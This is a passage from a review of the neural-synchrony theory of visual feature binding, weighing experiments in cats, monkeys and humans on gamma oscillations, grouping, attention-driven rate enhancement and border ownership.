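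Shadlen and Movshon also doubt the usual correction for chance and stimulus-driven coincidences, which pairs spikes from different trials. This correction cannot remove coincidences that arise because the whole cortex is more excitable on some trials than on others. The objection is fair for broad peaks in a cross-correlogram, but it explains the cat results less well, because their correlograms often have the narrow, repeating peaks of a shared 40 Hz rhythm. Slow changes in excitability could make two sites oscillate strongly on the same trials, but they would not align the individual cycles.

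The most far-reaching objection is that the contours of ordinary objects rarely all run in one direction. The outline of a cup contains edges at every orientation, and when the cup moves, the neurons that respond to those edges signal different local directions. In the 1989 experiment, synchrony was strongest between neurons with the same preferences and weakest when their stimuli moved differently. Taken at face value, this result suggests a mechanism for joining the pieces of a straight line, which is much less than binding an object.

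### Different orientations, areas and hemispheres

Engel and his colleagues published three further experiments in 1991, one of which bears on both the gap and the variety of contours. They recorded from groups of neurons in area 17 with overlapping receptive fields but different preferred orientations. A single bar of intermediate orientation excited both groups, and they fired in synchrony. Two crossing bars, each suited to one group, excited them about equally well, but the synchrony weakened or vanished. The fields overlapped, so there was no gap to fill, and neurons with different orientation preferences can evidently synchronise.

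The single bar activates both groups of neurons, but it still has only one orientation, unlike a cup, whose contours have several. It is also a mediocre stimulus for both groups, whereas each of the two bars is a good stimulus for one group, so the conditions differ in more than the number of objects.

The other two experiments showed how far synchrony extends. In one, neurons in area 17 synchronised with neurons in another visual area. Any theory in which timing joins different kinds of feature requires synchrony between areas, because areas specialise in different features.

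In the remaining experiment, neurons in the left hemisphere synchronised with neurons in the right. Carmeli, Lopez-Aguado and colleagues (2007) explain in *A Novel Interhemispheric Interaction* that the left and right halves of the visual field project to separate hemispheres, and that connections between the hemispheres are abundant near the representation of the midline. An object straight ahead therefore excites neurons on both sides of the brain, and the cortex has to join the two halves somehow. Engel's group found that the synchrony disappeared in cats with a severed corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the hemispheres.

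Cutting the corpus callosum leaves the paths from the eyes to the cortex intact, so a shared rhythm inherited from the retina should have survived the surgery. The synchrony must therefore have come from connections between cortical neurons. This does not answer Shadlen and Movshon's central question, whether correlated firing indicates anything more than which neurons are connected. Evidence that it does would require synchrony between the same neurons to change while their connections stayed the same.

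### Moving plaids

The best cat experiment of that kind used plaids, which are two overlapping sets of stripes drifting in different directions. People see a plaid either as a single patterned surface moving in an intermediate direction or as two striped surfaces sliding across each other. An experimenter can make either perception more likely by changing the brightness of the patches where the stripes cross.

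Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2000) showed anaesthetised cats plaids, which are two overlapping sets of stripes that can look like one surface or two. Binding by synchrony predicts that two neurons preferring the same direction will synchronise in both cases, because they respond to the same set of stripes, which always belongs to one surface. Two neurons preferring different directions respond to different sets, so they should synchronise only when the two sets look like one surface.

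Lima, Singer and colleagues report in *Synchronization Dynamics in Response to Plaid Stimuli in Monkey V1* that the recordings matched both predictions. Pairs with the same preferred direction and receptive fields that overlapped or lined up fired together in both conditions. Pairs whose preferred directions differed by more than 20 degrees and whose fields did not line up fired together only when the plaid looked like a single surface.

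This is much stronger evidence than the three bar displays. The stripes move in the same directions in both conditions and cover the same area, so neither condition has a gap. The neurons that changed their synchrony were responding to contours with different orientations, the case in which the 1989 experiment seemed to count against the hypothesis. However, the crossings differ in brightness between the conditions, so the stimuli are not identical, and the claim that a cat sees what a person would see rests on analogy.

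This result, the best from cats, has not generalised well to primates. Lima and colleagues, who included Singer and worked at the same institute, recorded from V1 in four monkeys. A single set of stripes produced a strong gamma rhythm. Adding a second set to make a plaid sharply reduced the rhythm in the spikes and raised the frequency of the field potential by about 10 per cent. These changes did not depend on whether the plaid would look like one surface or two. Lima and colleagues judged it unlikely that V1 binds the features needed to separate surfaces, and suggested that higher areas do so. The monkeys were awake and the cats were not, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other.

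Synchrony in the cat also changes with stimulus properties other than grouping. Biederlack, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2006), in *Brightness Induction*, showed cats a striped disc inside a striped surround. To human viewers, the disc looks brighter when its stripes differ in orientation from the surround's, or when they have the same orientation but are shifted out of line. In the cats, changing the orientation raised the firing rates of neurons responding to the disc without changing their synchrony, while shifting the stripes raised their synchrony without changing their firing rates. Biederlack and colleagues conclude that rate and synchrony are complementary ways of making a response stand out.

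This result shows that synchrony can vary independently of firing rate, as binding by synchrony requires. But if synchrony also signals how bright or conspicuous something looks, synchronous spikes cannot serve as an object label for the neurons that receive them. The shifted stripes may also separate the disc more clearly from its surround, in which case grouping and brightness changed together.

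### Cats with a squint

Singer's group looked for a link between synchrony and perception in cats with a squint, whose eyes point in different directions. Animals that grow up with a squint do not combine the images from their two eyes normally, and few of their cortical neurons respond to both eyes. In *Squint affects synchronization of oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex*, König, Engel and colleagues (1993) analysed 153 pairs of responses in such cats. Cells that responded mainly to the same eye synchronised as often and as strongly as in normal cats, but cells that responded mainly to different eyes synchronised significantly less. Individual sites were still as likely to oscillate as in normal cats.

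The pattern fits the hypothesis, since a brain with a squint does not need to bind the two eyes' images, but it fits equally well with an account in which synchrony reflects wiring. König and colleagues conclude that a squint alters interactions within the cortex as well as the input from the eyes. Singer's theory predicts that experience will change the wiring in this way. The experiment supports that part of the theory but does not show whether synchrony contributes to perception.

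A squint can also cause amblyopia, poor vision through an eye that is itself healthy. In 1994 Roelfsema, König and colleagues compared neurons driven by the normal eye with neurons driven by the amblyopic one. Both groups responded about equally strongly to bars and gratings, but the neurons driven by the amblyopic eye synchronised less, especially in response to fine gratings. Because the firing rates could not explain the poor vision, the researchers proposed that the reduced synchrony was responsible.

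Shadlen and Movshon find several faults in this study. The behavioural tests were incomplete and showed quite severe visual deficits in both eyes, so the cats may not have had amblyopia in one eye only. Most other laboratories find that amblyopia does change how individual neurons respond, so the normal responses reported here are suspect. The difference between the eyes was statistically significant in only two of four cats tested with bars and one of three tested with gratings. With so few animals, the result is only preliminary. Singer's group later used squinting cats to study binocular rivalry, which concerns visibility more than grouping.

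### How common are the oscillations?

In the 1990s, laboratories disagreed about how often the rhythm occurs. Singer's group, Eckhorn's group and a few others found oscillations in about half of their recordings. Shadlen and Movshon report that most other laboratories found them in 2 to 5 per cent.

The difference matters because long-range synchrony seems to depend on oscillation. König and colleagues showed in 1995 that nearby neurons can synchronise without oscillating, but that neurons more than about 2 millimetres apart very rarely do. If only one site in thirty oscillates, distant sites will seldom synchronise, and synchrony could hardly explain binding, which happens all the time in vision.

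Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistical test. Gray and Viana Di Prisco applied two tests to the same 144 recordings from alert cats. The test introduced by Ghose and Freeman compares the strength of the rhythm with the average at much higher frequencies and counts any ratio above 1.5 as an oscillation. It classified 85 per cent of the recordings as oscillating. The other test requires the rhythm to exceed both what random spike trains with the same firing rate would produce and most of the values from shuffled trials. It classified 26 per cent as oscillating. Gray and Viana Di Prisco consider the stricter figure more accurate than both the first figure and their own group's earlier estimates, in effect conceding that "about half" was too high for that kind of measurement.

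They also argue that a strict test on pooled trials misses real oscillations. The frequency drifts from trial to trial, and adding a trial at 35 Hz to one at 50 Hz blurs both rhythms. In one recording, eight of ten trials oscillated significantly but their sum did not. When trials were counted individually, more than half of the sites oscillated on at least a tenth of them. This criterion is lenient, since a session had 10 to 20 presentations of the stimulus and one or two rhythmic trials could meet it. But the result shows that the rhythm is intermittent, so a single percentage of oscillating sites is hard to interpret without knowing how they were counted.

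Results vary as much between individual animals as between laboratories. In the three alert cats, 9, 12 and 39 per cent of recordings showed oscillations, and one cat accounted for 32 of the 38 positive cases. Among 11 anaesthetised cats, the share ranged from 0 to 64 per cent. A laboratory that used only two or three animals could therefore have found oscillations to be absent, rare or common, depending on the animals.

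The results also depend on whether the electrode records single neurons or groups. Gray and Viana Di Prisco show a neuron that has no rhythm of its own but fires in step with its neighbours' rhythm, so a survey of single neurons will find fewer oscillations than a survey of groups. Synchrony between groups can likewise make it seem that more individual neurons take part than really do. In *Neuron participation in a synchrony-encoding assembly* (2006), 53 of 54 recordings from groups of neurons in the cat showed significant synchrony for at least one stimulus, compared with 30 of 40 pairs of single neurons isolated from the same sites. In one example, two groups synchronised in response to a stimulus, but the pair of neurons isolated from them did not.

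Several of the low counts came from monkeys, including recordings outside V1, which suggested that the rhythm might be specific to cats. *Incidence and stimulus-dependence of gamma-band neuronal oscillations* (2000) argues against this, reporting a prominent rhythm in V1 of alert macaques that closely resembled the cat's. By 2022 the rhythm's existence was no longer in dispute. In *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations*, Foster and Bartoli (2022) call visual gamma highly robust across species and say the remaining debate is about its function.

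### Alert cats

Gray and Viana Di Prisco recorded from alert cats mainly to address the suspicion that anaesthesia causes the rhythm. They trained three hungry cats, using puréed cat food as a reward, to keep their gaze within 1 to 1.5 degrees of a central spot for up to three seconds while bars moved across the screen. One cat learned the basic task in two weeks, and another took up to three months.

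The rhythm was at least as strong in the alert cats as in the anaesthetised ones. It appeared in 38 of 144 recordings from the alert cats, at an average of 41 Hz, and in 25 of 148 from the anaesthetised cats, at an average of 40 Hz. One cat dominated the alert sample, so the higher count may not reflect a real difference, but anaesthesia clearly does not create the rhythm. An experiment by Munk, Roelfsema, König, Engel and Singer (1996) also suggests this. Activating the reticular formation, a midbrain region that arouses the cortex, strengthened both the gamma rhythm and stimulus-specific synchrony in cat visual cortex. The rhythm's persistence under anaesthesia is a problem for the claim about awareness, though not for the claim about binding.

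In the alert cats, the rhythm's frequency also depended on how fast the stimulus moved. It rose by about 1.5 Hz for each extra degree per second, over a range from 36 to 60 Hz. This could help to separate objects that move at different speeds, because rhythms at different frequencies drift out of phase. It could equally separate the parts of a single object. When a rod turns about one end, the tip moves across the visual field faster than the middle. If the difference is 4 degrees per second, the rhythms they evoke would differ by about 6 Hz and slip by a whole cycle every sixth of a second, unless connections between the two cortical sites synchronized them.

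Gray and Viana Di Prisco answered the objection about anaesthesia only for the rhythm and for synchrony among neurons at a single electrode. They did not repeat the experiment that had suggested binding, which compared synchrony between distant recording sites in response to one long bar and to two short ones. They also did not test whether the cats saw the bars as one object or several, since the food reward depended only on looking at the spot.

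## Monkeys that report what they see as grouped

An anaesthetised cat cannot show whether it sees one surface or two, so the plaid experiment relied on what people see in the same display. A trained monkey can answer by moving its eyes or releasing a lever. If the task depends on grouping, a correct answer is good evidence that the monkey grouped the contours on that trial. If binding by synchrony is right, the pattern of synchrony should match that grouping on the same trial. An awake monkey can also pay attention and has normal feedback from higher areas, so anaesthesia could not easily explain the pattern's absence.

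In some experiments, awake monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point while shapes appeared elsewhere. These experiments avoid anaesthesia, but researchers still have to assume that the monkeys see the shapes as people do.

### One bar or two in area MT

Andreas Kreiter and Singer published the most favourable result in 1996, from monkeys that only had to hold their gaze still. They recorded from pairs of sites in MT, an area of visual cortex specialised for motion. The two sites in each pair had overlapping receptive fields, but their neurons preferred different directions of movement. The two groups of neurons tended to fire in synchrony when a single bar moved across both fields, but the synchrony weakened or disappeared when two bars crossed the fields, each moving in the direction that one group preferred.

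Engel and his colleagues had found the same effect in area 17 of anaesthetised cats, so the monkey result shows that it does not depend on anaesthesia and is not confined to cats. Both experiments share a weakness, because the single bar is a poorer stimulus than the pair for at least one group of neurons. Bars also excite a neuron only while they cross its receptive field. Lima and colleagues point out that the repeating stripes of a plaid can keep neurons active for much longer.

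### Textures, plaids and partly hidden shapes

Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse tested whether synchrony separates a figure from its background, the case von der Malsburg had used to illustrate his theory in 1981. For *Neuronal synchrony does not represent texture segregation* (1998), they recorded from pairs of sites in V1 while monkeys viewed textured scenes. A typical figure in such scenes is a square patch of short lines that tilt one way, surrounded by lines that tilt the other way. If synchrony marks the figure, two sites responding to it should synchronise more than a site responding to the figure and a site responding to the background. Most often, the two kinds of pair were equally synchronous.

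Firing rates in V1 do separate the figure from the background. Roelfsema reviews recordings in which neurons fire more strongly when their receptive fields lie anywhere on the figure, and the extra firing stops abruptly just outside the figure's edge. So V1 has information about the figure that the synchrony between its neurons does not reflect.

Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) used the plaid test to study neurons in area MT. They trained one monkey to report whether it saw one surface or two, so they did not have to guess what it saw. Lima and colleagues report that the synchrony between neurons showed no consistent relation to whether the stripes moved as one surface. The neurons' direction tuning did change with how the plaid looked, which means that MT's firing rates reflected the difference.

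Lima and colleagues added a task to their plaid recordings in V1. One monkey watched a set of stripes, then a second set appeared in front of or behind the first, and the monkey had to respond when the first set became brighter. It was correct 92 per cent of the time, so it was clearly distinguishing the two surfaces. Yet the second set disrupted the rhythm in the spikes of neurons responding to the attended stripes, much as it had when the monkey was attending to neither set. If synchrony labels a surface, those neurons should have stayed synchronised.

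Palanca and DeAngelis (2005), in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?*, looked for a flaw that could have produced the earlier positive results. They note that previous studies had concentrated on neurons whose receptive fields overlapped or lay along one line. They sampled pairs in MT more broadly and used partly hidden objects. When part of a shape is hidden, the image near the receptive fields can be the same whether the visible edges belong to one object or two, so any difference in synchrony must come from grouping.

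Spike synchrony depended little on grouping. Gamma synchrony between field potentials could be significantly stronger when the edges belonged to one object, but the difference was small compared with the variation between sites. It also shrank when the experimenters removed image differences near the receptive fields, so at least part of the field potential effect came from the local image.

### Following a curve without moving the eyes

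Curve tracing tests grouping across space more directly, because the monkey cannot find the right answer from any small part of the display. Each trial goes as follows:

1. The monkey looks at a small red point.
2. Two curves appear, each with a larger red circle at its far end. One curve, the target, is connected to the point. The other is a distractor.
3. The monkey keeps its eyes on the point and follows the target curve mentally.
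4. It then moves its eyes to the circle at the end of that curve.

Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse recorded from V1 during this task for *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (2004). If receptive fields 1 and 2 lie on the target and receptive field 3 lies on the distractor, binding by synchrony predicts that sites 1 and 2 will synchronise with each other but not with site 3.

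According to Roelfsema, the neurons showed no gamma synchrony. The peaks in their cross-correlograms were about 100 milliseconds wide, which indicates a slower rhythm, and the correlation coefficients were around 0.01. The peaks were about as high for pairs of neurons on different curves as for pairs on the same curve. In one of the three monkeys, the neurons did not synchronise in either case. The researchers could also design displays in which grouping reduced synchrony.

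A coefficient of 0.01 can represent a noticeable increase in synchrony, depending on how finely the experimenter divides time. If two neurons each fire 40 times a second, chance alone makes them fire within the same millisecond 1.6 times a second. With 1-millisecond bins, a coefficient of 0.01 would raise that to about two, an increase of a quarter. But the coefficient was the same within a curve and between curves, so this synchrony in V1 could not have distinguished the target from the distractor. That damages the synchrony hypothesis more than the coefficient's small size does.

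A different kind of correlation did depend on the grouping. A neuron's firing rate varies from trial to trial, and the rates of two neurons may rise and fall together without their individual spikes coinciding. This covariation was strongest between neurons responding to the same object. Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse attributed it mainly to fluctuations in attention, which raise or lower the firing of all the neurons responding to the attended curve.

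The curve-tracing result is limited as evidence against the synchrony hypothesis because the monkeys may have been doing a different kind of grouping. Tracing requires attention and takes a few hundred milliseconds, whereas Lima and colleagues describe synchrony as a possible basis for grouping that happens before attention. But the textured figures stand out without any tracing, and synchrony did not mark them either.

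### Binding by rate enhancement

In Roelfsema's rival account, a neuron's firing rate conveys two things at different times. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an image appears, activity passes from lower to higher visual areas, and the rate reflects how well the image matches the neuron's preferred feature. Feedback from higher areas and connections within each area then raise the rates of the neurons that respond to one object. In psychological terms, attention spreads over that object, and its features become bound as attention reaches them.

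This can solve the problem of the red square and the green circle. Suppose each of the four neurons fires 40 times a second at first, and attention to the square raises the rate for its features to 60:

| Neuron | Red square, green circle | Green square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 40 |
| Green | 40 | 60 |
| Square | 60 | 60 |
| Circle | 40 | 40 |

The rates now differ between the scenes. With two objects, labelling one also binds the features of the other, because only "green" and "circle" remain in the first scene. If a blue triangle is added, the square is still bound, but four neurons remain at 40, and we cannot tell from their rates whether the triangle or the circle is blue.

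In curve tracing, the extra firing spreads along the target curve. Roelfsema and Arezoo Pooresmaeili recorded from V1 and found that neurons near the start of the target curve began to fire more than those on the distractor after about 113 milliseconds, and neurons near the far end did so after about 240 milliseconds. This delay lasts about five cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm, so binding by rate enhancement is slow compared with what Singer claims for synchrony.

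The spread follows Gestalt cues such as connectedness, alignment and similar colour. It is faster when the two curves are far apart. Roelfsema suggests that higher areas, whose neurons have large receptive fields, can then trace the curve in big steps. When the curves are close together, a large receptive field would cover both, so V1 has to trace the curve in smaller steps.

People show a similar pattern with ordinary shapes. Jeurissen and colleagues placed two cues on line drawings and asked people whether both lay on the same object. They took longer to answer when the cues were farther apart and when the route between them passed through narrow parts. The researchers modelled the spread as a chain of circles that fill the interior of the object, with larger circles where it is wider. The number of circles between the cues predicted reaction times with a correlation of 0.76. The model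 was less accurate for recognisable objects, perhaps because feedback from neurons that respond to animals can link an animal's head to its legs without the spread passing through the body.

These reaction times support gradual grouping, but they don't show whether the spreading signal is a higher firing rate or synchrony, since either could pass from neighbour to neighbour. The evidence for firing rate comes from the recordings, in which firing rises along the target curve and synchrony does not change.

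Roelfsema also cites an experiment in which Kirchberger and colleagues used light to silence V1 in mice. Silencing the whole response left the animals largely blind. When the experimenters began silencing just after the first wave of activity, the mice could still detect a striped patch on plain grey but not a textured figure on a textured background. Late activity in V1 is therefore necessary for separating figure from background. But silencing removes both the timing of the late spikes and the extra firing, so the experiment does not show whether the separation depends on synchrony or firing rate.

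Contrast can obscure a rate label, because a bright unattended object may make neurons fire more than a dim attended one. Roelfsema answers that attention changes the firing of some V1 neurons a lot and of others hardly at all. The second group signals contrast, so comparing the two groups reveals the label. In recordings during curve tracing, researchers could read both contrast and attention from the same population at the same time, which supports this account.

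In Lima and colleagues' attention task, firing rates at the 31 V1 sites analysed did not differ significantly according to which set of stripes the monkey attended to. The monkey distinguished the two overlapping surfaces even though V1 showed neither the predicted synchrony nor the predicted difference in rate. This was one animal, and the rate difference may have been present in other areas, but the result shows that rate enhancement in V1 does not accompany every act of selection.

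In *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*, von der Heydt (2015) observes that the curve-tracing task cannot separate the effects of grouping from those of attention. The extra firing might be how the brain binds the curve, or it might result from attention selecting a curve that some other process has already bound.

### One object at a time

Binding by rate enhancement allows only one flexible group at a time. Roelfsema doubts that different firing rates could label several objects, because it is hard to see how a receiving neuron could pick out the object with, say, the second-highest rate. Synchrony has an advantage in principle, because it can label two or more groups at once.

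Roelfsema argues that human performance shows the same limit. When he and Roos Houtkamp gave people several curves to trace, the participants grouped only one curve at a time. People also struggle to respond to two stimuli in quick succession. The early processing of both can overlap, but the later processing of the second has to wait for the first. The curve result is the better evidence, since the delay might come from choosing an action rather than from binding.

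A fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds, and Roelfsema estimates that flexible grouping takes 100 to 300 milliseconds after the first wave of activity. That leaves time to group one or two objects before the eyes move, yet we seem to see many whole objects when we glance at a room. On this account, neurons tuned to familiar combinations of features represent most of those objects well enough, without flexible grouping, until attention reaches them.

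Recordings by von der Heydt's laboratory suggest that the brain can group the contours of several objects in parallel. Many neurons in V2, the second stage of visual cortex, respond differently to an edge depending on which side of it the object is on, a property called border ownership. One neuron fired strongly when an edge was the right side of a square, but hardly at all when an identical edge was the left side. Its receptive field was much too small to contain the square, so the neuron must have received information from far outside that field.

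When von der Heydt's group showed a monkey three objects and had it attend to one, border ownership signals appeared at all three and were only slightly stronger at the attended one. These signals can emerge within 10 to 35 milliseconds of the neuron's first response, much earlier than the enhancement in curve tracing. Each neuron favours a fixed side, so dedicated neurons encode border ownership, as they do Roelfsema's base groupings. The contours of other objects therefore need not stay ungrouped, even with the limit of one flexible group.

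### Synchrony between border ownership neurons

In 2008, Dong, von der Heydt and colleagues made the old comparison between one object and two, and also examined border ownership. They studied 32 pairs of neurons about 3 millimetres apart in monkeys that only had to hold their gaze. For each pair, they compared a four-sided figure that had one side in each receptive field with two separate figures that put the same edges in the same places. After they corrected for differences in firing rate, synchrony did not depend on whether the edges belonged to one figure or two. However, pairs that synchronised were more likely to consist of two border ownership neurons.

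von der Heydt explains this link with a circuit model. Hypothetical "grouping cells" in a higher area add up signals from edges that could form the outline of one object. They then send feedback to the same edge neurons and raise their firing. Two edge neurons that get feedback from the same grouping cell receive the same train of spikes, so they should tend to fire together. This should happen only when both neurons favour the side on which the shared object lies. If side preferences are evenly divided and independent, both neurons will favour a given figure's side in only a quarter of pairs, so averaging over all pairs could hide the effect.

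Anne Martin and von der Heydt tested this by sorting pairs of neurons according to their preferences. Consistent pairs synchronised more when responding to one object than to two, even when the neurons were far apart in the cortex. Inconsistent pairs showed no synchrony in either case. This is the best evidence from monkeys that spike synchrony can follow grouping. Some earlier negative results might have come from mixing different kinds of pair.

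The details do not fit Singer's version of the hypothesis. *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons*, a 2022 modelling study of these results, describes the synchrony as loose, on the order of tens of milliseconds. That is too broad to separate two objects within a 25-millisecond cycle. The synchrony also weakened when the monkey attended to the object, which it should not do if it is the label that binds the object's features.

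Attention increased the firing rate of the same neurons when the object was on their preferred side, while their synchrony fell. The modelling study reproduces the fall in synchrony with a circuit in which one class of inhibitory neuron suppresses another. In von der Heydt's model, synchrony indicates that two neurons share feedback from a grouping circuit. An experimenter can use synchrony to detect that circuit even if no other neuron uses it to bind features.

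Grouping cells could also bind the red square. A grouping cell represents only an object's position, size and rough outline, so the brain would not need a separate one for every colour. Attention to the square's grouping cell would make the neurons for the square's edges fire faster. Many of these neurons also respond to colour, so later stages would receive both "square" and "red" more strongly than "circle" and "green". This mechanism selects the object by raising firing rates, but it relies on a fixed circuit to find the edges that belong together.

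### Replies from the synchrony side

One reply to the negative results is that the experimenters recorded in the wrong area, since both Lima and colleagues and Shadlen and Movshon place the grouping above V1. That could explain the results from textures and curve tracing. But it would also undermine much of the evidence from cats, most of which came from the corresponding early areas. And it doesn't explain the two negative studies in MT, where Kreiter and Singer had found their effect.

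Higher brain areas might still use timing. Roelfsema discusses an experiment by Siegel and colleagues, who recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they remembered two items. Information about the two items peaked at different phases of the gamma rhythm, about 5 milliseconds apart, as expected if each object had its own phase. But the researchers could read out an item only about 7 per cent more accurately at the best phase than at the worst, so a neuron receiving input at the "wrong" phase would have received almost as much information about each item.

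Recordings from two neurons can still reveal synchrony, though sparse firing makes it harder to find. This counts against another reply, that two neurons are too small a sample of an assembly that may contain thousands, each of which skips most cycles. Suppose two neurons for the same object each fire in 8 of the 40 cycles in a second, chosen independently. They will share 1.6 cycles a second on average. Two unrelated neurons firing 8 times a second will fire within 5 milliseconds of each other only 0.64 times a second. Over 100 seconds that is 160 coincidences against 64, which is an easy difference to detect.

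The reply is stronger against studies with small or mixed samples. Lima and colleagues compared plaids that looked like one surface with those that looked like two in only nine single-electrode recordings and five pairs of separate electrodes. They also mainly analysed rhythmic activity, whereas the cat neurons had shown little sign of a rhythm when they synchronised in response to plaids. Martin and von der Heydt's results show that choosing the right pairs of neurons can matter as much as recording many pairs.

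Supporters can also point to the field potentials, which sum the activity of far more neurons than a pair of electrodes can isolate. Palanca and DeAngelis found an effect of grouping in the field potentials. In Lima and colleagues' attention task, the frequency of the field potential rose from about 70 Hz when the monkey attended to the front stripes to about 75 Hz when it attended to the back ones. But neurons in other areas receive spikes, not the field potential, and an effect that is absent from the spikes might reflect synchronised input that the local neurons do not pass on. Lima and colleagues also compare their frequency shift to the effect of changing a surface's brightness, which would make it a poor label for an object.

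A last possibility is that a slower rhythm than gamma does the binding. Gamma synchrony fades within a few millimetres of cortex, while alpha oscillations (8 to 12 Hz) can link neurons farther apart. Roelfsema objects that slow synchrony did not follow the grouping in curve tracing either, and that alpha weakens when people attend to what they see. He adds that some people have no alpha peak in their EEG, yet a serious binding deficit would cause obvious symptoms. This last point is weaker than the others, because a rhythm confined to small patches of cortex might not show up in scalp recordings.

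### Other roles for timing

In 2021, two years before Roelfsema's review, Singer restated the hypothesis in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*. He still holds that familiar combinations of features synchronise neurons and that this synchrony binds the features. When two contours overlap and move in different directions, the neurons should split into two groups, with synchrony only within each group. The plaid recordings from monkeys did not show this split.

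More recent work has kept Singer's link between synchrony and Gestalt grouping but dropped his claim that synchrony labels the features belonging to each object. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* (Zemliak, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a computer model of V1, synchrony reflected how closely a stimulus followed Gestalt rules such as proximity. The paper proposes that synchrony estimates how probable a stimulus is, given the visual experience stored in the connections between neurons. Synchrony would then indicate that an arrangement is familiar, which could explain why aligned bars synchronise neurons so well and arbitrary curves do not, but not how the brain links the colour of the red square to its shape.

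A 2024 study of monkeys, *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway*, describes neural activity that varies more slowly than gamma oscillations. The researchers placed two drifting gratings side by side within the receptive field of an MT neuron while the monkey attended elsewhere. Some neurons responded as if only one grating were present, firing at close to the rate for one grating on some trials and close to the rate for the other on the rest. For example, a neuron that fires 20 spikes to one grating alone and 60 to the other would fire about 20 on some trials and about 60 on others, though it might be expected to average them and fire about 40 each time. The fluctuation did not occur when the two stimuli fused into a single object.

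Switching of this kind could ease the limit of one object at a time, since different neurons could represent different objects while attention is elsewhere. But it would bind features only if all the neurons responding to one object switched together. A receiving neuron would also need some way to identify which object each group was representing. Shadlen and Movshon raised the same difficulty about reading synchrony.

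## When and where gamma oscillations appear in visual cortex

If gamma oscillations bind features in everyday vision, they must occur when people look at ordinary scenes as well as at bars and gratings, and the neurons responding to one object must share the rhythm. Whether these conditions are met depends heavily on the image.

### Contrast sets the frequency

Contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern, from 0 per cent for uniform grey to 100 per cent for black on white. Ray and Maunsell (2010), in *Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use in computation*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques and found that gamma frequency rises steadily with contrast. When the contrast changed over time, the frequency quickly followed. When the contrast of a large stimulus varied from place to place, groups of neurons only 0.4 millimetres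 apart oscillated at significantly different frequencies. They concluded that gamma is a poor candidate for binding, at least in V1, and that it arises from local interactions between excitation and inhibition.

Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, describe the relation in V1 with a simple formula:

frequency in Hz = 25 + 0.25 × contrast in per cent

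Consider a striped cushion that the sun has faded on one side, so that its contrast is 80 per cent on the fresh side and 60 per cent on the faded side. By this formula, the fresh side drives neurons at 45 Hz and the faded side drives them at 40 Hz. If both groups start in step, they fire at these times, in milliseconds:

| 40 Hz group | Nearest firing of 45 Hz group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
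| 25 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| 75 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 88.9 or 111.1 | 11.1 |
| 125 | 133.3 | 8.3 |
| 150 | 155.6 | 5.6 |
| 175 | 177.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |

The groups' frequencies differ by five cycles a second, so they drift through a full cycle relative to each other in 200 milliseconds. In that time they fire within 5 milliseconds of each other in only three of the eight cycles, about as often as two unrelated rhythms would. The responses to the two halves of the cushion would fall out of step and back into step within a single fixation. A different cushion with 60 per cent contrast would produce a response at the same frequency as the faded half. This calculation treats the groups as independent, but neighbouring patches of cortex are connected and can pull each other into step.

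### Size, colour and regularity

Gamma's strength varies with the image even more than its frequency does. Enlarging a grating strengthens gamma in V1 but lowers the neurons' firing rate. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity in Human Early Visual Cortex* reports the same divergence in human visual cortex, along with a fall in gamma frequency as the grating grew. Higher contrast raised both gamma and firing. Gamma strength is therefore not just another measure of firing rate, which a supporter of binding by synchrony would welcome. But large, uniform gratings produce some of the strongest gamma, and they are among the easiest images to group.

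Gamma strength also depends on colour and brightness. Han and colleagues review recordings from macaque V1 in which red surfaces produced stronger gamma than other colours, and black surfaces produced a clear gamma peak while white ones produced a weak peak or none. In humans, Bartoli, Bosking and colleagues (2019), in *Functionally Distinct Gamma Range Activity Revealed by Stimulus Tuning in Human Visual Cortex*, also found a preference for red and orange. Mice show the opposite brightness preference, with strong gamma in the light, and their rhythm originates partly in the retina and thalamus. Han and colleagues argue that evolution would probably have conserved the rhythm across species if it had an essential role in perception.

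Roelfsema argues from these preferences that if gamma matters for perception, the stimuli that produce a lot of it should have some special status. He knows of no evidence that they do. For binding, the prediction would be that people combine the features of a red square more reliably than those of a green one.

In an experiment by Shirhatti and colleagues, slight discontinuities in a stimulus also greatly reduced gamma. Foster and Bartoli, who describe the experiment, suggest that the rhythm may help the brain predict regular input. People usually still see a slightly broken pattern as one pattern, so a signal that binds its parts should survive the break.

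### The dispute over natural images

These results made it doubtful that ordinary scenes, with their small parts and mixed contrasts, would produce gamma at all. Brunet, Bosman and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Cortical Gamma-Band Activity During Free Viewing of Natural Images*, tested this by letting two macaques look freely at 65 photographs. A grid of 252 electrodes on the brain's surface recorded from much of the left hemisphere. In V1, every photograph produced a significant increase in gamma, with a peak between 50 and 80 Hz. The increase was larger than the one between 150 and 200 Hz, so a broad rise in power does not explain it. Photographs of oranges and bananas had the strongest effect. The monkeys regularly ate these fruits, and the researchers suggest familiarity or appetite as the reason but tested neither.

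The frequency of the rhythm changed even while the photograph stayed the same. After each eye movement it fell, reaching 30 to 40 Hz after about 80 milliseconds, and then returned to its earlier level.

Hermes, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Dependence of Gamma Oscillations in Human Visual Cortex*, used intracranial EEG in people and came to a different conclusion. Two patients viewed gratings and random noise patterns, each for half a second. Of 34 electrodes over the first three visual areas, 33 recorded a narrow gamma peak for at least one grating, but only two recorded one for noise. The noise raised power across a broad range of frequencies at 28 of the electrodes, so the neurons were clearly responding to it.

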